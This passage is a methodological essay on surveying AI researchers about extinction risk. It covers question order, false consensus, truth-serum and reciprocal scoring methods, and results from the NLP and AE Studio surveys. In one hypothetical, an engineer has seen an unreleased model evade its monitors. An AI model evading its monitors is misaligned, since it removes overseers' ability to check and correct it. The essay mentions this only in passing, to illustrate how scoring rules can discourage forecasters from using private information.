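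Philosophers were less accurate on most other questions, and the average individual error was 14.8 points. They predicted that 70.5% of their colleagues would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but 89.9% would. They also expected 67.7% to call aesthetic value subjective, but 45.7% did. Professional philosophers outside the target group did slightly worse, with an average error of 16.7 points.

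Respondents underestimated support for their own positions by 2.5 points on average and overestimated support for opposing positions by 1.4. Guesses pulled towards the middle can produce this pattern without any influence from people's own views, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the false consensus effect. For example, if 90% of philosophers would divert the trolley and everyone guesses 70%, nine in ten respondents underestimate support for their own side.

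### What the first question does to the second

When a survey asks respondents for both their own belief and an estimate of their peers' beliefs, they answer the second question with the first in mind. In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, Smith quotes the survey methodologists Schuman and Presser, who say that order effects can be very large and hard to predict. In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) divide answering into four steps: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs, forming a judgement and choosing a response.

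A question about colleagues probably distorts later answers most by changing which beliefs respondents recall. According to *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement*, many respondents recall only a sample of their beliefs, favouring those that come to mind most easily, and earlier questions on related topics affect which ones do. A researcher who has just imagined her colleagues laughing at extinction risk may then find it easier to recall reasons not to worry.

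When a survey asks experts for their own belief first, the question about peers can't influence that answer. Their own answer may still affect their peer estimate, because someone who has just typed 20% may start from that number and adjust too little. They may also exaggerate how many colleagues agree with them, to make their answer look normal.

Asking about peers first protects the peer estimate from the respondent's own answer, but the peer estimate can then bias that answer. A respondent who has just written that the typical colleague says 1% may, with that perceived norm in mind, hesitate to write 20%. They may also adjust their own answer to look consistent with what they have said about people like themselves. This is usually the more serious error, since newspapers and policymakers quote respondents' own beliefs.

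When a survey alternates the two questions item by item, respondents state their own belief before seeing any question about peers only on the first item. From the second item on, they have just answered a question about colleagues and know another is coming. A survey that puts peer questions at the end of each section, as Michael and colleagues did, has a weaker form of the same problem in its later sections.

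Asking respondents for all their own beliefs in one block and all their peer estimates in another avoids this. It also makes anchoring harder, because few people remember exactly what they answered thirty questions ago. Krueger and Clement separated the blocks further in their study of 40 personality statements. Students answered for themselves, spent five to ten minutes on an unrelated task, rated how socially desirable each statement was, did another unrelated task, and then estimated how many people would agree with each statement. They still gave their own views too much weight, so remembering a recent number can't be the whole cause.

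Asking respondents for their own views and their estimates of peers' views in separate sessions, as in the philosophers' survey, puts the most time between the two answers. However, respondents can still remember their positions and may discuss the survey with colleagues between sessions. Many also don't return for the second session.

### The evidence on order

The main early evidence comes from Mullen and colleagues, who in 1985 combined 115 tests of the false consensus effect from 23 studies. They found a moderate effect overall, as Zubrod and colleagues recount. Krueger and Clement add that the effect was smaller when people gave their own answers before estimating others' answers, and when they judged many items or a very broad population.

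This is the opposite of what we would expect if people mainly anchored on their own answer or tried to justify it, since both should make the effect larger when people give their own answer first. But the studies in the meta-analysis that asked for own answers first may also have used different topics or populations, and several tests from one study are not independent evidence.

Assigning the order at random avoids this difficulty. In *A note on salience of own preferences and the consensus effect*, Dohmen, Quercia and Willrodt (2023) used a game in which one player can entrust money to another, who then either splits the proceeds equally or keeps most of them. Participants said what they would do as the second player and guessed how many of 20 others would split the proceeds equally, by choosing one of seven ranges.

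In a first laboratory run, Dohmen and colleagues found a stronger correlation between choices and guesses when participants chose first, the opposite of the pattern in the meta-analysis. They then repeated the experiment online with 286 people, enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first one. The correlation was 0.450 when people chose first and 0.444 when they guessed first. The order also made no significant difference to the choices or guesses themselves.

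The larger experiment deserves the most weight, and it suggests that question order matters little for the false consensus effect. But with 286 participants, the data are compatible with a difference of about 0.2 between the two correlations in either direction. The experiment also asked about a small sum of money, which participants can think about without wondering what their profession considers respectable. AI researchers reporting an extinction-risk probability may be more sensitive to a reminder of what colleagues think, so surveyors should measure the effect of order in their own survey.

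### Estimating the leak

Randomising the question order makes this possible. Suppose 800 AI researchers say whether they think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and estimate the share of their field that thinks so. A randomly chosen half give their own view first, and the other half start with the estimate.

| | Own belief first | Peers first |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 400 | 400 |
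| Share who hold the view | 40% | 30% |
| Average peer estimate | 36% | 30% |
| Holders' average estimate | 48% | 37% |
| Non-holders' average estimate | 28% | 27% |

Apart from chance differences, the two halves of the sample hold the same opinions when they open the survey. The 10-point difference in their own reported beliefs therefore estimates how much answering the peer question first lowered reported worry, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Answering for themselves first also raised people's estimates of their peers from 30% to 36%.

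Neither half gives the right average misperception by itself. It appears to be −4 points (36 minus 40) among researchers who answered for themselves first, and zero among those who guessed about peers first. The analyst should use only the first answer from each half, subtracting the 40% who hold the view in the self-first half from the 30% estimate in the peers-first half. The result is −10 points, so researchers underestimate their colleagues' worry by much more than the figure from either half.

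No such combination works for the gap between holders and non-holders, because calculating it requires both answers from the same person, and one of them always comes second. The analyst should report both gaps, 20 points in one order and 10 in the other. If the two gaps had been similar, readers could be more confident that question order was not producing them, although they would also be similar if each question influenced answers to the other equally.

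An ordinary survey can rule out a large leak but not a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point shift in a share near 40%, a survey needs about 4,200 people for each question order, more than any ESPAI wave has had in total.

Randomising the question order doesn't help if the survey reveals what peers think before asking either question. If respondents read that their colleagues' median is 5%, their peer estimate shows only whether they remember and believe that number, and their own answer may have moved towards it. An invitation that links to last year's results or a worked example that happens to use 10% can have this effect.

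### A recommended sequence

For a survey of AI researchers whose main purpose is to measure own beliefs, the following order works reasonably well:

1. Define the outcome precisely, for example as human extinction by 2100, without mentioning earlier results.
2. Ask for all own beliefs about AI risk in one block, and prevent respondents from going back to change them.
3. Ask about career, subfield and other neutral background.
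4. Define the reference group and ask for peer estimates on two or three of the same items, in the same words. For a share, request both the percentage who hold the view and the percentage who don't, and say how to treat "don't know".
5. Ask roughly how many members of the reference group the respondent has heard discuss the subject. The answers will be imprecise, but they help in judging how large a gap between holders and non-holders is justified.
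6. Only then show any information about peers.

A randomly chosen fifth of respondents should answer the questions about peers before stating their own beliefs. The other four fifths should state their own beliefs first, and the headline figures should come from them. With 1,000 respondents, this split can estimate the effect of question order on respondents' own answers to within about 8 percentage points, compared with about 6 for an even split, and it leaves 800 answers for the headline figures.

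The burden on respondents depends mostly on the number of peer questions. The philosophers' metasurvey asked for seventy percentages for the named positions alone, and only 216 members of the target group responded, compared with 931 for the main survey. Bourget and Chalmers attributed the difference to the mental effort involved, though having to fill in a second questionnaire probably contributed. At half a minute each, three peer estimates and the question about conversations would add two minutes.

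Some people will still quit when they reach the peer questions. In the recommended order, they have already given their own beliefs, so the survey loses only their guesses about peers, whereas in the peers-first group it loses both. If a quarter of the 200 people in that group quit, the survey loses 50 of 1,000 answers about respondents' own beliefs. The analyst should report how many people quit in each order. If worried researchers are more patient with hard questions than unworried ones, the peers-first group will look more worried even if the order changed nobody's answer.

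## Rewarding honest answers when the truth is unknown

Even when a survey's questions are carefully worded and ordered, respondents can answer carelessly or say something they don't believe. Forecasting tournaments discourage both by paying for accuracy. Many use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance expects a score of 0.16 if she reports 20%, and about 0.18 if she reports 5%. The Brier score is called a "proper" scoring rule because a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting her true belief.

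In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the white paper that launched LEAP, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) use this score for questions such as whether AI will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. They warn that even a proper scoring rule can fail if large prizes go to the top performers, because forecasters then have a reason to give extreme answers.

Slow payment is a problem for extinction questions, but a worse one is that a forecaster can collect her money only if humanity survives. Whatever she believes, she earns the most by reporting a 0% chance of extinction, and waiting until 2100 to pay her wouldn't change that.

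*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, proposes adding "intersubjective" metrics, which score people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. Several methods now score answers against other people's answers, some rewarding people for saying what they believe and others for guessing what the group will say.

### The Bayesian truth serum

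In the method that Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed, each respondent picks an answer and predicts what share of respondents will pick each option. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted. The score of a respondent who picks answer *k* is

log(*x̄ₖ* / *ȳₖ*) + α × Σⱼ *x̄ⱼ* log(*yⱼ* / *x̄ⱼ*)

Here *x̄ₖ* is the share of respondents who picked *k*, and *ȳₖ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (the exponential of their average logarithm). The sum runs over all possible answers, and *yⱼ* is the respondent's own prediction for answer *j*.

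The part before the plus sign is the information score. It is positive if the respondent's answer is more common than predicted and negative if less common. The part after the plus sign is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The surveyors choose α, a positive number that sets how much predictions count. If they set it to 1, the respondents' scores add up to zero.

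In Michael and colleagues' NLP survey, 17% of respondents agreed with a statement about scaling up existing methods, while the average prediction was 47%. With that ordinary average standing in for the geometric mean, the information scores are:

- for agreeing, ln(0.17/0.47), or about −1.02
- for disagreeing, ln(0.83/0.53), or about +0.45

Someone who predicted 47% would also have a prediction score of 0.17 × ln(0.47/0.17) + 0.83 × ln(0.53/0.83), or −0.20. With α set to 1, adding this to the information score gives a total of −1.22 for someone who agreed and +0.25 for someone who disagreed. The exact information scores use a geometric mean, which is never larger than the ordinary average, so they would be at least as high for both answers.

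Prelec's result concerns expected scores. If others answer honestly, a respondent should expect her honest answer to score best, given what she knows when she fills in the form. Honesty doesn't guarantee a good score, and the 17% did badly even though they presumably meant what they said.

### Why honesty pays in expectation

If the researcher who knows nothing about her colleagues' opinions thinks AI could cause human extinction, she should estimate that 67% of the field agrees with her. A colleague who rejects the view should estimate that 33% of the field holds it. She therefore expects two-thirds of the field to predict 67% and one-third to predict 33%, for an average prediction of 56%. Her own estimate is higher, so she expects her view to be more common than people predict. The colleague also expects his view to be more common than people predict.

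If they allow for their uncertainty about the true share, each expects an information score of +0.14 for answering honestly and −0.63 for lying.

The method avoids favouring the consensus because people who know they are in a minority have the same incentive. Suppose everyone in the field has heard from the same seven randomly chosen peers, only one of whom is worried. A worried researcher should then estimate that 30% of the field is worried, and an unworried one should estimate 20%. The worried researcher expects the average prediction to be 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 20%, or 23%, so she thinks her view is more common than people predict, even though she is sure that most of them disagree with her.

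The general proof uses a similar idea. In a large group of honest respondents, the information score for an answer reflects how well someone with that opinion could have predicted the actual spread of opinions. A respondent who claims an opinion she doesn't hold is in effect making that prediction from false evidence, so she should expect to do worse. The prediction score is a proper scoring rule, so she also does best to report the shares she really expects. If everyone else is honest, she has no reason to be dishonest, which makes honesty an equilibrium.

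The proof makes several assumptions:

- All respondents start with the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided, before they take their own opinion into account. Economists call this a common prior.
- Respondents who hold the same opinion draw the same conclusion from it about the group, and those who hold different opinions draw different conclusions.
- The group is so large that one person's answers barely affect the averages.
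- Respondents reason correctly from their evidence, want a high score and expect the others to be honest.

AI researchers don't have a common prior, since safety researchers and academics hear from very different colleagues. Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If everyone expected everyone else to swap "agree" and "disagree" in their answers, doing the same would score just as well. The scoring rule doesn't prevent this, though it is unlikely to happen.

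### What false consensus does to the scores

The incentive to be honest exists only because people treat their own view as evidence about others. If worried and unworried respondents make the same estimate of the worried share, they expect the same score from each answer, so they have no incentive to answer honestly. The incentive is also weak among people who know a lot about their peers' views. The researcher who knows nothing about her colleagues can expect to score 0.77 points more by being honest than by lying. If everyone has heard from the same hundred peers, evenly split, the difference falls to 0.02.

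Excessive false consensus strengthens the incentive to answer honestly, because it makes respondents expect a larger reward for honesty than they should. In the invented community of rival camps, half the researchers were worried about extinction, but the worried put that share at 65% and the unworried put it at 35%. If a worried researcher knows roughly what each camp predicts, she expects an average prediction of 0.65 × 65% + 0.35 × 35%, or 54.5%, well below her own estimate of 65%. If both camps had given their own views the right weight, she would have expected an average prediction of about 50% and a true share of 52.5%.

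Half the community is worried and the average prediction is also 50%, so both answers have an information score close to zero and honesty isn't rewarded. Respondents who see their scores after every round may begin to doubt the surveyors' assurance that honest answers score higher.

A misperception that everyone shares does more damage. In the quiet majority, 60% were worried but the average estimate of that share was 40%. Honest answers therefore score about +0.41 for the worried and −0.41 for the unworried. An unworried researcher who had noticed how many colleagues were keeping quiet could gain 0.81 points by pretending to be worried. In the NLP survey, someone who agreed with the statement about scaling could have gained 1.47 points by misreporting in the same way. If everybody had noticed, the predictions would have changed and the gain would have disappeared, so the temptation is limited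 to people who understand the field better than their colleagues do, who are unfortunately the people surveyors most want to hear from.

A low information score is therefore no sign of insincerity. It may only mean that the respondent's side is smaller than people think.

The method would also be awkward to use for extinction-risk probabilities. Respondents would have to choose a band, such as 3–10%, and predict the share of colleagues in every band. A single prediction of zero for a band would make the geometric mean of its predictions zero, so the surveyors would have to forbid zeros. Few respondents would check the mathematics, so most would have to trust that answering honestly is in their interest.

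Murphy and colleagues mention a related method called choice matching. Surveyors pay a respondent partly for how well she predicts the group's answers, and partly for how well others who chose the same answer predict them. She expects people who share her opinion to reason as she does and so to predict well, which gives her a reason to answer honestly and be grouped with them. A bounded scoring rule keeps the payments finite, but the method still needs people with different opinions to make different predictions.

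### Surprisingly popular answers

The truth serum doesn't identify which side is right, but in 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same two questions to try to do so, in a paper listed in MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, one that got a larger share of the votes than people predicted.

Suppose surveyors ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known, and 65% of respondents say yes. Those respondents predict that 80% of people will say yes. The 35% who say no suspect that many others will get it wrong, and predict that 71% will say yes. The average prediction is 77% for yes and 23% for no. Since 35% said no, which is more than the predicted 23%, the rule picks "no", even though most respondents said yes.

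This works because respondents don't know for certain whether Philadelphia is the capital. If it were, perhaps 90% would say yes, instead of 65%. Their predictions therefore lie between 65% and 90%, so the actual 65% must fall below the average prediction. If Philadelphia were the capital, the 90% who said yes would exceed the average prediction.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy found that their rule beat majority voting on questions with known answers, such as state capitals. According to MIT, researchers are applying the truth serum in areas that include chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasting. In most of these areas, some people know things that others don't, and they can often see why the others would go wrong.

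It is much less clear who those people would be for extinction risk. The rule works only if opinion would differ between a world where AI will cause extinction and one where it won't, and if respondents have some idea how it would differ. But researchers in the two worlds might so far have tested nearly identical models and read the same papers. If half of them would be worried in either case, we can't use the difference between votes and predictions to tell which world they are in.

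The difference may instead reflect who talks most. In the quiet majority, worry is surprisingly popular because the worried keep their views to themselves. If the unworried kept quiet instead, the rule could pick their side on the same evidence about AI. For the NLP statement about scaling, the rule picks "disagree", which may be correct, but a vocal minority that had convinced everyone it was large would produce the same numbers.

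Surveyors could test the rule on short-term AI questions, such as whether any system will pass a particular benchmark by December. Success would be some evidence that the rule works on other questions where some respondents have inside knowledge, but it would not settle whether anyone has such knowledge about extinction.

### Predicting the other team

Reciprocal scoring leaves the respondent's own opinion out of the calculation. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) ask forecasters to predict other forecasters' forecasts. In a simple version, the organisers divide forecasters into two teams that can't communicate and pay each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median.

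Hopefully, both teams will aim for the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the teams expect the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the Schelling point, the one people converge on without communicating. For example, a forecaster asked how many cars Americans will buy next year expects the other team to look up recent sales, so it makes sense for her to do the same.

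Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could later check. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on the actual outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to find the right answer when there is evidence to find. It is weaker evidence that the method works for questions about extinction, because the test could only include questions whose answers would become known.

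Suppose every member of both teams privately gives extinction a 20% chance but expects the other team's median to be 3%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median in percentage points, a forecaster expects to lose 289 points by reporting 20% and none by reporting 3%, so everyone reports 3%. Both medians are then 3%, all the forecasters collect the full payment, and each seems to have been right about the others. The scoring has turned pluralistic ignorance into a unanimous forecast that hides their real beliefs.

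Any number would work in place of 3%, as long as everyone expected it. On a question with little evidence, forecasters may converge on a well-known figure such as the ESPAI median, which would make a new forecast look like independent confirmation of an old survey.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. An engineer who has watched an unreleased model evade its monitors may privately double her estimate of the risk. If she doubts that anyone on the other team has seen anything similar, she earns more by reporting her old estimate. A survey that scored people inside AI companies this way would lose some of the inside information it was meant to collect.

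Organisers can still use the method by asking for a respondent's own belief first, without a reward, and paying only for the prediction. The prediction may also help them find good forecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggests testing people's ability to predict how others will judge long-range scenarios, explanations and ways to reduce risk. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include intersubjective measures among five kinds of clue for spotting skilled forecasters when outcomes are years away. But predicting forecasters is a different skill from predicting AI, and nobody can check how closely the two are related when the question is about extinction.

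### When the panel votes on the outcome

LEAP has another way of making vague questions scoreable, which is to ask panelists what the panel will say in the future. Murphy and colleagues list three such questions in the first three waves, all of which depend on the panel's opinion at the end of 2030:

- What percentage of panelists will choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best match for the general level of AI progress?
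- What percentage of the expert panelists will agree that each of seven problems, including hallucination and shallow reasoning, is a serious limitation of the best AI systems?
- What percentage of them will say that each of eight factors, including cost and regulation, has significantly slowed the adoption of AI?

Unlike reciprocal scoring, this method compares a forecast with a later vote by people who will have seen several more years of AI. If AI systems are outperforming the best human engineers by then, many panelists will presumably notice, so the vote will contain some information about the world. A second team's forecast, made at the same time as the first, reflects only what forecasters already think.

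The drawback is that each answer combines a belief about AI with a prediction of how colleagues will judge it. This does little harm in the questions about limitations and barriers, where "serious" and "significantly" are matters of opinion, but it does more in the question about progress, because readers want to know what experts expect from AI.

LEAP scores this kind of point estimate by squared error, so the best answer is the average share the forecaster expects. The four invented panelists below should all answer 23%.

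| Panelist's view of the panel | Own probability that progress is rapid | Expected share choosing "rapid" if it is | Expected share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Usually right | 16% | 90% | 10% | 23% |
| Often confused | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Slow to admit rapid progress | 46% | 50% | 0% | 23% |

One of these panelists thinks rapid progress is nine times as likely as another does, but their answers do not show this difference. The real panel's average of 23% is just as hard to turn into a probability.

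The white paper's first version nonetheless presented the answers as probabilities, 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Its stated reason for using averages was that respondents "assign probabilities that sum to 100%".

Critics raised two objections. Some of the institute's public summaries left out the words "best matching", so readers took 23% to be the chance that everything in the rapid scenario would happen, including prize-worthy novels and new cures for cancer. A panelist who expected most but not all of it could still choose "rapid" as the closest of the three scenarios. Someone who expected hardly any progress had to choose "slow", even though that scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. The institute quickly accepted this objection.

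The other objection was that a share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. One of the white paper's authors initially defended the use of probabilities, arguing that the judgement of a well-chosen crowd is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. Karger, another author, gave the example of a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking him to predict his peers' answers yields useful information, and the organisers can reward him if he is right.

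Karger's example is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't justify reporting the answer as a belief about AI. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the error had no large effect on the paper's five main findings, each of which had other support. That seems fair, since this was one question out of eighteen. But readers still can't tell from the corrected report how many respondents misread the question, so the 23% remains difficult to use.

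The critics suggested splitting the question into three. Panelists would first give their own probability of rapid progress, then the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and finally the share of the panel they expect to choose it if progress really is rapid. The organisers could score only the predictions about the panel in 2030, not the panelists' own probabilities.

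LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, did part of this. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert answered 80% and expected the panel to agree by 2050 if it ever does.

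This question asks for the probability of an event, so the answer can't be mistaken for a share of votes, but the question still concerns the panel's vote about AGI. If an expert thinks the panel will take three years to recognise AGI, her answer of 2050 means she expects AGI in 2047. The institute wrote in its heading that most experts expect AGI before 2100, which is a fair summary only if the experts trust the panel to recognise it.

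A vote can't resolve a question about extinction, because nobody would be left to vote if it happened. LEAP could ask panelists to predict what share of the panel will, in 2030, give extinction at least a 10% chance, and then count the answers that year. That would measure how well panelists predict their colleagues' opinions, and someone could score well while being wrong about the danger.

For a survey of extinction risk, it makes sense to pay respondents a flat fee for reporting their own beliefs and a bonus for accurately estimating their peers' answers. LEAP already pays its experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, whatever they answer, plus prizes for accuracy. Peer estimates can be checked as soon as the survey closes, provided the question is about the people who respond. Engelmann and Strobel's experiments suggest that a bonus won't remove people's bias towards their own view when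 information about others is hard to retrieve. But it would at least give respondents a reason to try, without encouraging them to misreport what they believe about AI.

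## What AI researchers believe about one another

Three surveys between 2022 and 2025 asked AI researchers, or experts close to the field, what they believed and what they thought their peers believed. The surveys covered NLP, AI alignment and conscious computers. Respondents misjudged one another on many questions. But on the question closest to extinction risk, whether AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, their average guess of their peers' views was almost exactly right.

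### The NLP survey

In May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 NLP researchers, about 5% of the field as they defined it. The answer scale had four points and no neutral option, and both "agree" and "weakly agree" counted as agreement, so even a slight leaning towards a statement was enough to count. Respondents also predicted how much of the field would agree, choosing from 20-point bands. To average these predictions, Michael and colleagues used the midpoint of each band, so "0–20%" counted as 10%.

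| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction | Usual prediction for a view with that much support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | 30% |
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% | 50% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% | 58% |
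| Decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% | 39% |

The last column allows for people's tendency to guess near the middle when they are unsure. Respondents made predictions about 32 statements. In a straight line fitted to all of them except the scaling statement, each extra percentage point of actual support raises the average prediction by only half a point. The line gives an average prediction of about 30% for a view with 17% support. This survey's usual pull towards the middle therefore accounts for 13 points of the 30-point error on scaling, and the other 17 need a different explanation. No other statement was as far from the line.

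Some of the other large errors were in the same direction. Respondents expected 47% of the field to agree that better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems of machine learning, but only 25% did. They expected 42% to agree that linguistics or cognitive science would clearly inspire at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030, but 61% did. They seem to have overestimated their colleagues' faith in data and computing power and underestimated their faith in theory. Not every error in this direction is informative, though. For example, 72% thought the field focused too much on scale and respondents predicted 58% on average, but the line gives 57% for a view that popular.

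Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of scaling did not reflect what most researchers thought. This is plausible because 18% of respondents regularly posted about NLP research on Twitter, while 58% followed the discussion there without posting much. A few enthusiasts could therefore shape everyone's impression of the field. Some predictions also matched men's opinions better than women's. For example, respondents predicted on average that 38% would consider explicit linguistic structure necessary for some important problems, close to the 42% of men who did but far from the 65% of women.

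Respondents may also have been right about the field, and the sample may have been unusual. About 73% of the sample worked in academia, and Michael and colleagues suggest that respondents may have expected more industry researchers, who are closer to large-scale work. They could check this explanation for a statement that NLP should take more from other sciences. The average prediction was 53% agreement, but 85% of academics and 68% of industry researchers agreed, so the prediction would have been too low for any mix of the two groups. For scaling, 47% could be the field's true figure only if opponents of the statement were more than four times as likely as supporters to fill in the survey. That difference seems too large for an unusual sample to be the full explanation.

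### A majority that underestimated itself

Of the respondents who took a side on the scaling statement, 83% disagreed with it, while the average prediction implied that only 53% would. This underestimate resembles pluralistic ignorance but falls slightly short of the definition, because the average respondent still expected a bare majority to disagree.

Other statements fit pluralistic ignorance better. For example, 67% of respondents agreed that most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value, but the average prediction was that 48% would. Michael and colleagues suggest that the critics may be less willing to speak in public. The averages suggest that many respondents agreed while predicting that less than half of the field would, but an analyst would have to count these people to confirm pluralistic ignorance.

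It is tempting to call the scaling result false consensus, since respondents were wrong about what their colleagues thought. But showing a false consensus effect takes separate figures for supporters and opponents, and the published figures for each statement pool everyone's guesses. The average of 47% could have come from any of these splits:

- Supporters of the statement guessed 70% on average and opponents guessed 42%, a large false consensus effect.
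- Both sides guessed 47%, which is no effect at all.
- Supporters felt isolated and guessed 30%, while opponents guessed 50.5%, the reverse of the usual effect.

The averages show that the opponents didn't, on average, exaggerate how many people agreed with them. Even if every supporter had chosen the highest band, with its midpoint of 90%, the opponents' average estimate of support would still have been about 38%. So the opponents must have put their own side at no more than about 62% of the field, when it was 83%. They may still have given their own side a higher share than the supporters gave it.

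An analyst could settle the matter by running Krueger and Clement's correlation test on the NLP researchers' individual answers. Each respondent gave their own view and an estimate of their peers' views up to 32 times, not far short of the 40 statements in Krueger and Clement's study.

### Catastrophe and AGI

Michael and colleagues conclude that the field knew AGI was controversial. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Opinion on the two AGI statements was split almost evenly, so someone who chose the middle band for both without thinking would have been wrong by only 7 or 8 points. The average predictions were somewhat closer than that.

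The same caution applies to the statement about nuclear-level catastrophe. In this survey, average predictions tended to be too high for views with less than about 43% support and too low for more popular ones. Predictions for views near 43% therefore look accurate whether or not respondents know much about them, and support for the catastrophe statement, at 36%, is not far from that. Still, respondents did know something, since they correctly predicted much less agreement with this statement than with the other three about AGI and major risks.

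The researchers were less accurate about the societal effects of automation, underestimating agreement by 16 points. The line predicts an error of almost exactly that size, so the error can be explained without assuming that researchers who expected a revolution kept quiet about it.

These results are mildly reassuring for a researcher who worried about catastrophe in 2022. They give no sign that the typical colleague underestimated how many people shared the worry, as happened in the invented community with a quiet majority. But an average can hide large errors in both directions. For example, respondents predicted on average that 35% would agree that governments should regulate NLP, which was close to the true 41%, yet 31% of respondents chose the 0–20% band.

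The catastrophe statement also measured something different from an extinction-risk probability. Some respondents might use "plausible" for anything possible, others only for something likely. Their comments show that they also imagined different events. Some thought it ridiculous that anyone would give an AI system control of nuclear weapons, while others pictured a system making a small mistake during a tense crisis. Michael and colleagues argue that this ambiguity affects respondents' own views and their predictions equally, so comparing them is fair. That is reasonable, but a researcher could know that 36% of colleagues call a catastrophe plausible without knowing whether their median probability is 1% or 10%.

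### Confidence and accuracy

Researchers' certainty about what others in the field believe was no sign that they were right. Michael and colleagues asked respondents how confident they were in their predictions of the field's views, and the 5% who called themselves "completely confident" had the largest average error, at 20.9 points. The "slightly confident" had the smallest, at 18.5 points, even though they skipped fewer questions. The completely confident did not differ significantly from any group except the slightly confident. There were only about fifteen of them, too few to conclude that confidence makes predictions worse.

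Someone who chose the middle band for all 32 statements would have had an average error of about 17 points, measured from the band's midpoint. If Michael and colleagues measured individual errors in the same way, even their best group did slightly worse. Averaging everyone's predictions cancels some of the mistakes and reduces the error to 12 points. So the field as a whole had a rough idea of its own opinions, but a single member's predictions were a poor guide to them.

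All these figures, including the 17% and the field's mistaken estimate of it, describe the field in mid-2022, before ChatGPT. In the final version, published in 2023, Michael and colleagues already wondered how far opinions had moved since the survey, and cited an argument that GPT-4 was a step towards AGI.

### Alignment researchers and effective altruists

In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, according to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The company donated $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Researchers were eligible if they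 had a current grant for alignment work, and effective altruists if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

Respondents rated statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", first in the form "I think X" and later in the form "I think the community as a whole believes X". The alignment researchers were good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found promising. They knew that interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations of AI systems were the most popular, and that theoretical work was much less popular.

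They did worse on these subjects:

- **AGI within five years.** Most did not expect it, but they predicted that the community did.
- **Making AI safer and making it more capable.** They predicted that the community would see these as incompatible goals, while most researchers disagreed with that view. Two respondents complained that the questions were unclear.
- **Progress before AGI.** They were more hopeful than they expected one another to be about making significant progress on alignment in time.
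- **Other disciplines.** More than 55% thought alignment should draw on more fields, though they expected the community to be lukewarm.

The effective altruists were even more clearly wrong about their community's views on AI. They expected the community to rate AI risk and other existential risks as the most promising causes, with an average of 4.43 out of 5. The actual average was 3.84, and the community rated global health and animal welfare higher. Respondents also predicted that more than 40% would agree that the movement should focus mainly on causes concerned with the long-term future, but only about a quarter did.

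These results look more like the opposite of false consensus, although AE Studio groups them under "misprediction/false consensus effect". Most alignment researchers did not expect AGI soon but thought the community did. AE Studio has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can check whether respondents also projected their own views onto others.

The wording of the peer questions makes the size of the errors hard to judge. Suppose every researcher somewhat disagrees that AGI will arrive within five years. A respondent who knows this should strongly disagree that the community believes it will, because she is certain that the community doesn't. She would then look wrong by a full point on the scale, because her answer measures how sure she is about the community's view, while the answers it is compared with measure how sure researchers are about AGI. The cases where respondents got the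 direction wrong are more convincing, since this confusion can't easily turn disagreement into agreement. AE Studio suggests that a better tool would ask people to predict the whole distribution of answers.

The phrase "the community as a whole" is also vague. According to AE Studio's summary of the written comments, researchers described their community as small, insular and too dependent on a few thought leaders. A respondent who sees it that way might report what the leaders think. Similarly, AE Studio suggests that effective altruists judged the movement's priorities by where its main funders put their money, since the funding matched their predictions better than it matched their own views.

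### Criticism of the AE Studio samples

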